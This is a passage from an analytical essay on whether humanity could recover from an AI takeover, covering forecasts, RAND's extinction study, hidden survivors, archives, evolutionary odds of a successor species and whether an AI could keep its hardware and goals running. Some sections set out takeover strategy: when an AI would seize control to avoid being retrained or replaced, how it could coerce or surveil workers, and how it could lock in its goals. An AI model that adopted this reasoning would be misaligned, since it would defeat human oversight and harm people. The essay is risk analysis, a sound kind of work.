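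The shares are also rough because each is one median divided by another, which is not the answer a typical forecaster would have given if asked directly. They also depend on which forecasters one trusts. The share for AI was only about 5% among the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and 8% among the five AI experts who were best at this.

Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that in a parallel survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents were asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were either used to probabilities or already had considered views.

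Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, despite months of argument and prizes for persuasion.

The participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, and some of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. This is a reason to distrust the low AI forecasts somewhat. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about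 equally accurate, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how worried they were about the long run.

The argument that people are too scattered to kill depends partly on the cost of finding them. The last thousand goats on Santiago Island cost about $2,000 each to remove. Suppose that finding a person in hiding cost a thousand times as much, or $2 million. Finding two million people would then cost $4 trillion, which is less than 4% of what the world economy produces in a year. Any government would find that difficult, as would an AI in the ruins of a war, but an AI that had run the world's industry for several decades could probably afford it.

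The other part of the argument is that an AI would have no reason to bother with them. This is more persuasive, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts it up to the point where people start to rebuild. The forecasters' raccoons are safe because they will never make computer chips, but a remote community that recovered would stop being harmless at about the time it became easy to see. Some teams also recognised that an indifferent AI's industry might displace remote communities anyway, and one imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

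The tournament's 78-year deadline also matters, because if an AI seized power in 2090 and hunted down the last survivors in 2150, that would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants made forecasts assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The superforecasters' increase might reflect the time an AI would need to kill the survivors, or just the extra century in which a takeover could happen.

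The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supports the view that the time limit explains some of the disagreement. People worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger still disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Their views were closer when they considered the next thousand years, and when they included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction by 2100 can therefore be much less sceptical about a permanent loss.

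### RAND on dispersal

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, tested the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. It found that how much dispersal helps depends on the weapon.

Living in a remote place would help most against nuclear weapons and not at all against powerful greenhouse gases. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, there are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

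Pathogens were the difficult case. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not cause extinction. A combination of pathogens might kill more, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither show that extinction was likely nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

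The study also considered combined attacks. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived. Dispersal is a weaker defence against combined attacks, since the first would leave fewer groups of people and later attacks could concentrate on them. But all of RAND's scenarios require an AI that intends extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected to RAND's starting point. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, compares an AI takeover to a military conquest. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI could take control in a similar way and then take its time killing people, perhaps by ordering some of them to kill others.

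That argument seems right about control but weaker on dispersal, because a government can surrender only for people it can speak for. Nobody could surrender on behalf of an uncontacted people in the Amazon. The AI would still have to find them, though with the rest of humanity under its orders it could use human searchers as well as machines.

### Hiding and rebuilding

People can hide in remote places for decades, but growing food can give them away. The Lykovs, a family of religious dissenters, fled into the Siberian forest in 1936, and nobody found them for more than 40 years. Then in 1978 a helicopter pilot carrying geologists noticed their garden on a mountainside, far from any known settlement. The pilot wasn't looking for them, and an AI searching for survivors could find such a garden sooner.

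The Lykovs could not replace their metal pots when they rusted through, so they cooked in birch bark, which they couldn't put on a fire. The mother starved to death after a summer snowfall killed their crops. If everyone else had died in 1936, the family would have kept the species alive for a time, but they would have come no closer to rebuilding civilisation.

A larger group could do better, but people in hiding have to avoid most of what would help them recover, such as using more land as their numbers grow, trading with other groups for materials and skills, and running furnaces to make tools. A community that gave these up for safety would also lose the skills that go with them, as small populations tend to. In the tournament, 6,000 people living like this in 2100 would count as humanity avoiding extinction.

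The people who first went into hiding would know why, but their descendants would have to take the reasons on trust. A thousand years is about 40 generations, and if each had a 95% chance of keeping to the rules about smoke, fields and radio, the chance that all of them did so would be about 13%. Some generation would probably decide that the old stories were exaggerated and start to build. If the AI had failed by then, their building would begin the recovery, although they might have to rediscover basic skills such as smelting iron.

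## Could stored knowledge or a newly evolved species start civilisation again?

People who came out of hiding after a thousand years would have lost much of what their ancestors knew. A backup is stored knowledge, seeds, DNA or embryos meant to help someone restart civilisation later. Unlike a refuge, it needs no food and gives off no heat, so it could lie in the ground for as long as an AI stayed in control. It could also outlast humanity and help another species, if one evolved that was able to use it.

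### Existing archives

The best-known backup is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic and holds more than a million samples of crop seeds. Scientists have already used it to recover from a local disaster. When the civil war in Syria cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from Svalbard and grew them in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild the collection. They relied on fields, trained staff and an airline to do this. Even frozen seeds eventually die, so the vault also depends on people who grow fresh ones and send them in.

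In 2020 the software company GitHub put a snapshot of the public code on its website into a film archive in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. GitHub hopes that this Arctic Code Vault will last 1,000 years. Anyone with a magnifying lens could read the guide that comes with each reel, but most of the film stores source code as patterns of tiny squares that would be impractical to decode without a computer, and the code wouldn't help people who were still trying to make iron.

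*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) reviews many projects to preserve human knowledge and the materials they use. Most estimates of how long the records will last come from the projects' own makers.

| Archive or material | Form | Expected lifetime | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-disk | Blu-ray disc with a glass coating | 1,000 years | A Blu-ray drive and a computer |
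| Rosetta disk | Pages of text etched in nickel | 10,000 years | A microscope |
| Memory of Mankind | Tiny text on clay plates in a salt mine | 1 million years | A magnifier |
| Quartz glass | Marks made by a laser inside the glass | 13 billion years | A sophisticated optical reader |

Quartz glass could hold by far the most data, up to 360 terabytes on a piece the size of a coin, although the inventors of the storage method had recorded only a short text by 2018. But a society that could build a device to read the glass would have little need for instructions on how to rebuild. The etched disk and the clay plates are better suited to people who have lost their technology. The first Rosetta disks hold a thousand translations of Genesis, which would be more useful for studying languages than for farming, but the same method would work for a manual on smelting.

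Turchin and Denkenberger think a new technological civilisation would most likely appear in roughly 10,000 years if some humans survive, or in roughly 100 million years if none do, because a completely different line of animals would then have to evolve the necessary intelligence. A date in between is less likely, since it would take a disaster that killed every human but spared the great apes, and a pathogen that deadly might well infect apes too.

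An underground bunker would be durable enough for an archive meant for human descendants, since caves have preserved human remains for about a million years. An archive for another species might have to last 100 million years, and hardly anything on Earth stays in place that long. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore recommend burying it near one of the Moon's poles, where the surface changes very slowly. A company called Lunar Mission One planned to drill a hole there and fill it with data, hair and DNA, but had trouble raising the money. The Arch Mission, which hopes to scatter thousands of archives around the solar system, sent its first disk, containing Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, into orbit around the Sun in 2018.

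Turchin and Denkenberger also want the other species to bring humans back. They propose that the archive contain human DNA or frozen embryos, along with recordings of how people live and raise children, because they think a person raised without human culture would not be fully human. Keeping a body intact for 100 million years would require slowing its chemistry by a factor of about 50 trillion, so that the whole period did no more damage than a minute normally does. In return for recreating humans, the species would get a record of how humanity died and what people had tried to do about it, but nothing could force it to recreate them once it had read the record.

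If recovery means the return of a self-governing civilisation, the other species' own civilisation would count, but a few recreated humans living under that species' control would not.

### Who finds the backup first?

A backup is useful only if someone finds it, understands it and has the means to act on it. Designers therefore try to attract attention. The text on the Rosetta disk starts in large letters that shrink as they spiral inwards, which shows anyone who picks it up that there is more to read. Memory of Mankind plans to distribute tokens with a map to the salt mine. For the Moon, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking the site with a geometric figure of small craters or trenches around the archive.

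A beacon helps anyone who is looking, including an adversary. Suppose an AI has a probability *x* of finding an archive while it is in control, and would destroy it. Suppose people who search after the AI has gone have the same probability *x* of finding the archive if it is still there. The chance that the archive reaches them is

(1 − *x*) × *x*.

If people and the AI each have an independent chance *x* of finding an archive, the chance that people find it and the AI does not is (1 − *x*) × *x*. This is low for an archive that is very well hidden or very easy to see, and reaches a maximum of only 25% when *x* is 50%. If the AI had ten independent chances to find the archive for every one that people had, the formula would become (1 − *x*)¹⁰ × *x*, and the maximum would fall to about 3.5%.

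Several archives would have a better chance than one. If ten archives each had a 25% chance of surviving, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did, as long as finding one didn't help the AI find the others. Existing archives don't meet this condition because their owners have published their locations, and the vault on Svalbard is also marked by an illuminated artwork over its entrance.

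An AI that intervened only when people began to make chips might leave the archives alone, but the archives would then only help survivors reach that point sooner. Survivors would benefit much more from them if the AI had already failed. Even then, an archive might only save time, since Turchin and Denkenberger think survivors could probably rebuild most of civilisation without one, and by Parfit's reasoning a delay hardly matters. An archive would matter most if survivors could never get past some stage of rebuilding without it.

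### Would intelligence evolve again?

If nobody survives, recovery depends on evolution. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species that could build a radio, and complex life may have only another billion or so before the slowly brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that it is odd for the time intelligence took to evolve to be so close to the Sun's lifetime. The first depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. We would expect intelligence to take either far less time than the Sun allows or far more.

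If intelligent life usually evolved in far less time, people should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer. Most planets with life would then never produce intelligent observers, but observers on the rare planet that did would always find that evolution had produced them in time. This is an observation selection effect, in which people can only see evidence compatible with their own existence.

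On this theory, the slow part of the process is a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy with hundreds of throws but unlikely with only a dozen.

Suppose a planet is habitable for a period *T*, and intelligence requires *n* hard steps, each with a small and constant chance of happening in any year. The chance of completing all of them within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed before time runs out, the share that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Averaging over those planets gives an expected arrival time of

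∫₀ᵀ *t* × (*n* *t*ⁿ⁻¹/*T*ⁿ) d*t* = *nT*/(*n* + 1).

If we drop *n* points at random on a line of length *T*, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The last gap is the time left after intelligence appears, so its expected length is *T*/(*n* + 1).

The formula roughly estimates *n* as the time already used divided by the time remaining. When Carter first proposed the idea, astronomers expected the Earth to stay habitable for about another five billion years, roughly as long as it had existed, which suggested one or two hard steps. The remaining time is now thought to be only about one billion years, and Carter found that five or six steps fitted this better. The candidates are the origin of life, bacteria that make oxygen, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, large animals and people. The sixth step fits best if life began on Mars and later reached the Earth.

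Each step's improbability cancels out of the formula. A step that usually takes 20 billion years and one that usually takes 20 trillion would leave much the same pattern of dates on any planet where both happened. The dates are therefore some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but little evidence of whether a particular step would happen again.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the waiting times for four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each would take, giving equal probability to every tenfold range of waiting times. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that nobody could observe a history in which one of the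 transitions failed.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. On reasonable assumptions, they found a substantial probability that the odds of intelligent life arising on a habitable planet are below one in 10²⁴. But because of the selection effect, even an infinitely long waiting time is consistent with the dates. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the longest waiting time they allowed at the start, and they acknowledge that any choice of upper limit is controversial.

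Those odds are also for the whole sequence, starting from a lifeless planet. A disaster that killed every human but left birds, rats and lizards alive would undo only the last step, or perhaps the last few, so it wouldn't matter how hard it is for life to begin.

### The case against hard steps

There may be no hard steps at all, and humans may have evolved late because the Earth could not support them earlier. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, object that Carter treated the Earth's environment as unchanging. For most of the planet's history, the atmosphere had too little oxygen for humans. They estimate that people need at least half of today's level, and that the air has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Open fires, which industry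 would need, require even more oxygen.

Supporters of hard steps also point out that transitions such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this, including that a transition may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lines died out and left no recognisable fossils. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the structures for photosynthesis from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. They then found an amoeba whose ancestors seem to have begun doing the same thing independently about 100 million years ago. It has only two known close relatives that share the ability, and if all three had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know about this second acquisition.

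The first group to make an evolutionary transition may prevent others from following. The first bacteria to produce oxygen could have outcompeted later rivals before they had perfected the chemistry. Mills and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened with intelligence. Crows and octopuses use tools, and several species closely related to humans were alive until fairly recently, so humans may be alone because they drove their competitors to extinction.

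If that is right, human extinction in a pandemic would leave humanity's position open, and some other clever animal might eventually fill it. But an AI that took over and stayed in control would occupy that position, as humans do now, making such a successor unlikely.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-step model, but they don't claim to have disproved it. The earlier paper *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* also argued that the coincidence between the two timescales does not necessarily make civilisations rare. The oxygen explanation works best for the older transitions. It accounts for the lack of large-brained animals two billion years ago, but oxygen has been plentiful for 400 million years, and as far as anyone knows only one species has built an industrial civilisation in that time. Intelligence of this kind could therefore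 be fairly slow to evolve even if it isn't a hard step.

### How long the biosphere has left

Even a slow process could succeed with enough time. The brightening Sun is expected to eventually kill land plants, through either a lack of carbon dioxide or heat. Warmer, wetter conditions make rock react faster with carbon dioxide, which removes it from the air until plants can no longer photosynthesise. Most earlier studies expected the lack of carbon dioxide to kill them, in about a billion years. Turchin and Denkenberger use a more pessimistic figure of 600 million years for complex life.

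Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) modelled the process again in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, using newer data which suggest that warmth speeds up the reaction less than scientists had assumed. If so, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises for a while, and plants avoid starvation. They could then last for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until the heat kills them.

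The longer figure also depends on plants surviving at 65 °C. Graham and colleagues base this assumption on a grass that grows near hot springs and tolerates such temperatures around its roots only with the help of a virus-infected fungus. Across all the settings they tried, the remaining lifetime ranged from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years. Human-sized animals might die out sooner than the plants.

A longer future for life on Earth would also imply fewer hard steps. If the Earth has been available for life for about 4.5 billion years and has one billion left, Carter's formula gives between four and five hard steps. With 1.86 billion years left, it gives between two and three. These estimates are very loose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 12 steps would be statistically consistent with a biosphere that has about a billion years left.

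### What are the odds of a successor?

If only one step has to happen again, the calculation is simple. Let *t* be the time remaining and *w* the average waiting time for the step. The chance that it happens in time is

1 − exp(−*t*/*w*).

With one billion years left and an average wait of ten billion, the chance is about 10%. With an average wait of 132 million years, it is over 99.9%. The 132-million-year estimate comes from an online discussion of how civilisation might recover. One participant noted that humans evolved 66 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, assumed that the chance of this happening within that time had been 50%, and doubled the number.

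| Average wait | 0.5 billion years left | 1 billion years left | 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million years | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 400 million years | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

The waiting time matters far more than the lifetime of the biosphere, but it is also the number people know least about. The estimate of 132 million years is subject to the selection effect because it relies on the one case in which intelligence did evolve. Any species that asked how long it took to evolve after the last great extinction would find a wait short enough for it to have evolved. The estimate of 400 million years, roughly the period with enough oxygen for people, has the same weakness. The fossil record is compatible with every row of the table.

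Surviving apes would improve the odds because less would have to evolve again. Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived only several million years ago, and chimpanzees already have hands, large brains and a complicated social life. Suppose lizards would need two evolutionary steps, each with an average wait of one billion years, and apes had already completed the first. With one billion years left, the chance of completing the remaining steps would be 26% starting from lizards and 63% starting from apes. If the average wait for each step were ten billion years, the chance starting from lizards would be only about 0.5%.

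Apes could easily die out with humanity, though. They catch many human diseases and live in small, shrinking populations. They would also have to survive long enough to evolve further, and most of the species closest to humans have died out.

A successor species might also have trouble industrialising. Another participant in the online discussion pointed out that coal and oil have built up over hundreds of millions of years, so even a wait of 100 million years would replace only part of what humans had burned. Uranium would not come back. Phosphate, which farmers need for fertiliser, might be too thinly spread over the seabed to be worth collecting. A successor could therefore be as intelligent as humans and still remain a farming species. It would also have to get through its own dangerous period, in which it might destroy itself.

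### A message for another species

In *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) suggested helping such a species by leaving it a carefully chosen message. He roughly estimated that a programme costing about $10 million could make human extinction from causes other than AI about 1/300 less bad. This would be true if a successor had a one-in-three chance of finding and understanding the message, if understanding it raised the successor's chance of survival by one percentage point, and if the successor's future were worth as much as humanity's.

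The following year, Wiblin and Harris (2019) published an interview about the idea, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. Christiano guessed that if a disaster killed every animal larger than a lizard, the lizards' descendants would more likely than not travel into space one day, but that if only plants survived, there might not be enough time for that. He compared the message to one people today might send to the year 1700. It could explain how to build a very good windmill and how countries keep the peace, leave out the recipe for nuclear weapons, and warn that AI may be hard to control.

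The hardest part was getting anyone to notice the message, because over hundreds of millions of years, most of what is now the Earth's surface will be deep underground or gone. The most promising suggestion was to mark or modify a huge magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a new civilisation would probably discover fairly early. Radioactive waste might also work. Christiano was more confident about making the message readable. It could illustrate each of 10,000 concepts with a hundred pictures and a hundred sentences, and a civilisation that found it would probably put its best scholars to work on it.

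An archive on the Moon would be easier to preserve, but a successor could read it only after learning to fly there. Humans had nuclear weapons for more than 20 years before they landed on the Moon, so a warning about such weapons would have come too late for them. A younger civilisation could at least learn from a beacon visible through a telescope that someone had been there before.

By the time of the interview, Christiano thought $100 million was a more realistic cost. If the chance of extinction from causes other than AI is one in 1,000, a reduction of 1/300 is worth as much as lowering that chance by about one in 300,000. That is a large effect for $100 million, though whether it is good value depends on what else the money could buy.

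The proposal leaves out AI because an AI takeover would probably not leave the Earth vacant. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christiano finds few disasters that would kill humans and other large animals without destroying all life or "replacing ourselves with say AIs pursuing very different values". He thinks humanity is much more likely to lose its future by heading permanently in the wrong direction than by dying out, and that anything able to kill everyone would probably destroy most of the ecosystem too.

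That is a good reason to expect less from the message after a takeover, but leaving AI out completely seems too quick. If the AI killed everyone and then broke down while animals were still alive, humanity's successors would be the ones who most needed a warning about AI, but the message would first have to survive the AI. One suggestion in the interview is to bury thousands of copies, each with a map to all the others, so that a successor would need to find only one. An AI that wanted to destroy the copies could use the same map to locate them all after finding one.

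### Would an AI also stop successors?

An online discussion in 2020 concluded that, if another species could replace humanity, a disaster that kills only humans is less bad than one that also destroys the chance of a replacement. A pandemic would usually kill only humans. According to this argument, a misaligned AI would also eliminate any intelligent species that evolved later, for the same reasons that it eliminated people.

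Let *s* be the probability that a successor evolves and gets safely through its own dangerous period, and let *v* be the value of its future as a fraction of the value of humanity's. Human extinction then destroys a share of the future equal to

1 − *sv*.

If *s* is 80% and *v* is 0.5, extinction in a pandemic would destroy 60% of the future's potential value. A 1% chance of such a pandemic would then count for as much as a 0.6% chance of a takeover that allowed no successors. If *s* is only 10%, the loss rises to 95%, and successors hardly affect the comparison. The argument therefore matters only if intelligence evolves fairly easily and, separately, if its future would be worth having.

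One participant built a quick model of how much successors might reduce the total risk. It lowered Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next century from 16% to between 9.8% and 12%, though the participant warned that nobody should take the figures seriously. The participant also assumed that none of the disasters would affect the chance of a successor. Ord attributes about ten of the 16 percentage points to AI. If an AI takeover leaves no room for successors, the same proportional reduction applies only to the other six points, and the total falls to about 14%. AI would then account for roughly 70% of the risk instead of a little over 60%.

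It is harder to show that an AI would stop successors than that it would stop survivors. An AI might have to last for centuries or a few thousand years to defeat people in hiding, but it would have to last 100 million years to stop a species that takes that long to evolve. For an even chance of doing so, its risk of failing could not exceed about seven in a billion per year. An AI with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each year would outlast nearly all the hidden refuges considered earlier, but it would last only 10,000 years on average, a tiny fraction of the time the new species would need.

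How long an AI could last depends on engineering and on the stability of its goals. A new intelligent species would take much longer to evolve than humans would take to recover, so an AI could last long enough to prevent human recovery and still fail before such a species appeared. A takeover could therefore permanently end humanity without permanently ending intelligent life on Earth.

If the AI did last, stopping a new civilisation would take very little effort. A species able to design chips could not evolve unnoticed in a few years. Humans made the first computer chips about 10,000 years after the first farms and about 250 years after the first practical steam engines. An AI that looked at the Earth once a century would probably notice a new industrial civilisation before it became dangerous. The AI could do this from orbit and leave the planet alone the rest of the time.

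An AI that eventually failed could still prevent successors if it had already ruined the biosphere. If its industry had boiled the oceans, evolution might have to begin again from microbes or from nothing. On Carter's model with five hard steps, the chance of completing them all in one billion years is nearly 8,000 times smaller than in six billion, because it is proportional to the fifth power of the time available. Even if there are no hard steps, another intelligent species might not have time to evolve, because the atmosphere took billions of years to gain enough oxygen for people.

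Whether another species could start civilisation again depends partly on how the AI killed everyone. If it spread a pathogen and broke down a few centuries later, before its industry had grown much, it would leave behind forests and animals such as rats and crows, whose descendants would have perhaps a billion years to develop a civilisation. An AI that expanded as fast as it could might make the planet uninhabitable within decades, and then no successor could evolve there even if the machines stopped running.

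## Would the AI itself last long enough to block recovery?

Unless an AI ruins the planet first, it can block recovery only while its machines keep running, which at present depends on people. Technicians replace failed chips, crews mend power lines, and miners, chemists and lorry drivers supply the factories that make spare parts. An AI that killed or scattered these people too early might stop working soon afterwards, leaving an ordinary collapse with no AI to stop survivors from rebuilding. The argument's third premise, that the AI lasts for as long as anyone could rebuild, is therefore the most open to dispute.

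A self-sufficient AI can power, repair and replace its own hardware without human labour. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the RAND team counted this ability among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. The other three are extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, and the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident. An AI that only blocked recovery would not need extinction as an objective, but it would still have to keep itself running.

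An AI would need more than money to last long enough to block recovery. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospect of AI systems that could pay for their own operation and extend it. Such a system could rent servers and buy electricity as long as people ran the power stations. If those people died, it might still have money but be unable to make even simple repairs, such as replacing a blown fuse.

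### Living on scrap

In one online debate, a sceptic argued that any takeover violent enough to disempower people would also wreck the trade that keeps machines working. Power grids would fail within days, the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most, and robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months. The sceptic expected that AIs that had not already automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have very little computing power and fewer easily reached resources.

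The sceptic's opponent replied with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centres, to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, chips reportedly last for decades, and robots can repair each other. Rooftop panels often shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could work around this with car batteries and wire. The sceptic, who had overlooked the solar panel, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

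That concession covers only an AI that needs very little computing power. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages about 70 watts because of nights and clouds, so a 700-watt data-centre chip would need about ten panels and some batteries. An AI that needed 500 megawatts, as a very large data centre might, would need about seven million panels. Two robots could collect ten panels in a day or so, but they would wear out long before collecting seven million.

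The birth–death model of settlements also works for robots. Suppose each robot builds another once a year on average and breaks beyond repair once every two years. If there are two robots at first, the chance that they and all their successors eventually break is (0.5/1)², or 25%. With ten, it is about 0.1%. But if a robot needed three years to build another, robots would break faster than they were replaced, and all would eventually be gone however many there were at first.

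Robots could shape new limbs from scrap metal, but they could not make a new chip that way. An AI living on salvage would therefore have a deadline for learning to make chips. Suppose it starts with 100 million working chips, fewer than the sceptic's opponent expected it to find, and that they fail at a constant average rate:

| Years after the takeover | Chips left if they last 20 years on average | Chips left if they last 50 years on average |
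|---|---|---|
| 100 | 670,000 | 14 million |
| 300 | about 30 | 250,000 |
| 500 | probably none | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | probably none | probably none |

If rebuilding takes 300 years, the lower end of the sceptic's range, the AI might just be able to make new chips before its old ones run out. If it takes 3,000, the old ones run out long before then. Real chips fail faster as they age, which would leave the AI less time, but it could gain some by storing spare chips somewhere cold and dry until it needed them. Much also depends on how early the AI began work on a chip plant, since it would be most capable at the start, when it had the most chips to run on.

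### From power stations to chip plants

The AI would have to secure electricity first because everything else uses it. Coal plants usually keep only weeks or months of fuel on site, gas plants depend on a constant flow through pipelines, and nuclear reactors need fresh fuel every year or two. An AI without workers would probably rely on dams, wind farms and solar farms, which need no fuel but still have transformers and control systems that fail.

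Repair is harder to automate than routine production because breakdowns differ. A machine that makes identical bolts can't fix a burst pipe behind a wall. An AI could make repairs easier by designing buildings for robots, with wide corridors and standard parts, but until someone or something built them, its robots would have to work in places designed for people.

Chip-making is probably the hardest requirement. A modern chip plant carries out hundreds of steps in nearly dust-free rooms, with machines and chemicals from specialised suppliers in many countries. The sceptic's opponent thought an AI could use a much simpler process. Human manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light because it is fast. A beam of electrons can draw even finer patterns, and the equipment is far easier to build, but it is so slow that no company could profit from mass production with it.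 An AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with these machines and wait. The AI therefore might not have to copy today's industry, but it would still have to purify silicon, make vacuum pumps and produce dozens of chemicals, all with robots and chips that are wearing out.

The AI could avoid most mining for a long time by melting down cars, cables and buildings. Eventually it would need fresh ore and very pure minerals, and therefore excavators, explosives and refineries. To move materials and equipment, it would also need self-driving vehicles, ports that can unload ships without dockworkers, and machines to clear fallen trees from the roads.

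These industries depend on one another. Mines need power, power stations need spare parts, the factories that make the parts need metal, and all of them need chips. An AI that could make 99% of its parts by weight would still fail after using up its stock of the other 1%, which would probably be the most complicated parts.

Robots in late 2026 can do useful factory work, but they are a long way from maintaining all this. Industrial arms have welded and painted cars for decades, but mostly by repeating fixed movements on parts that always arrive in the same place. Google DeepMind and other companies are developing AI models that let robots handle less predictable jobs, and carmakers have tested humanoid robots in their factories. Those tests have mostly involved simple tasks such as moving parts, which is much easier than diagnosing and repairing a failed pump.

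If a repair took 50 steps and each succeeded 96% of the time, the repair would succeed only 13% of the time. If the robot noticed every mistake and could retry each step once, this would rise to 92%. Noticing and correcting mistakes may therefore matter more than a slightly better success rate, at least where a mistake doesn't break anything. A robot on a working production line also relies on people to supply parts, power and replacement robots. An AI that took over today would almost certainly need human labour, or else would have to rely on scrap for a very long time and be lucky, but this is much weaker evidence about an AI that takes over in 15 years.

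### Waiting, or keeping people at work

An AI that understood its dependence on people would have good reason to wait while they automated mines, factories and power stations for their own profit, and to act only when it no longer needed them. The sceptic in the debate expected successful takeovers to happen roughly this way, and compared them to Stalin's rise, which took years and drew on an existing party and state. On this view, the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI can do without people. That takes time, during which people could discover what the AI was doing.

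Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers might retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of gaining lasting control if it acts now, and a 60% chance if it waits ten years for industry to be automated and isn't replaced first. If there is a 95% chance that its developers replace it within those ten years, waiting gives it only a 3% chance. The AI's dependence on human industry makes an early takeover less attractive, but even an AI that reasoned well might attempt one. Some of these takeovers might fail because of that dependence.

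The AI could also take control and keep human workers. It might pay them, threaten them, or leave most of them in their old jobs without knowing who now owned the company. Governments have relied on local clerks and engineers to run conquered countries for centuries. Workers the AI could not replace would have some power over it, since they could strike or sabotage the equipment. Using that power would be hard if the AI watched all their communications, and harder still if a strike at the power station also cut off their own families' water.

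How the AI solved its labour problem would affect how easily people could recover if it later failed. An AI that depended on human workers would have kept alive people who knew how to run a power grid, so they could recover quickly. If it had waited for full automation, people might not have done that work for a generation or more. They would have to relearn it from records and machines not designed for human use.

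### Copying goals

Working hardware would not guarantee lasting control. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give reasons to think that control could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Lock-in means that one set of goals stays in control for an extremely long time. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that competently pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

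Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation wants something different. A constitution can preserve the founders' words, but nobody can ask them what they meant after they die. If the founder is a digital agent, its successors can store an exact copy and restart it whenever they disagree about the original goals. They can also run the institution with thousands of copies of the same agent, so no position has to pass to anyone with different goals.

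Stored data does decay, but error correction can repair it. In the simplest method, the AI keeps an odd number of copies and compares them regularly. Wherever the copies differ, it takes the majority's version as correct and fixes the rest. Let *ε* be the chance that any one bit, a single 1 or 0, goes wrong in one copy between yearly checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail at the same place, which has a probability of about 3*ε*². With five copies it is about 10*ε*³, and with seven about 35*ε*⁴. If *ε* is one in a million and the AI's description takes up a trillion bits, the results are:

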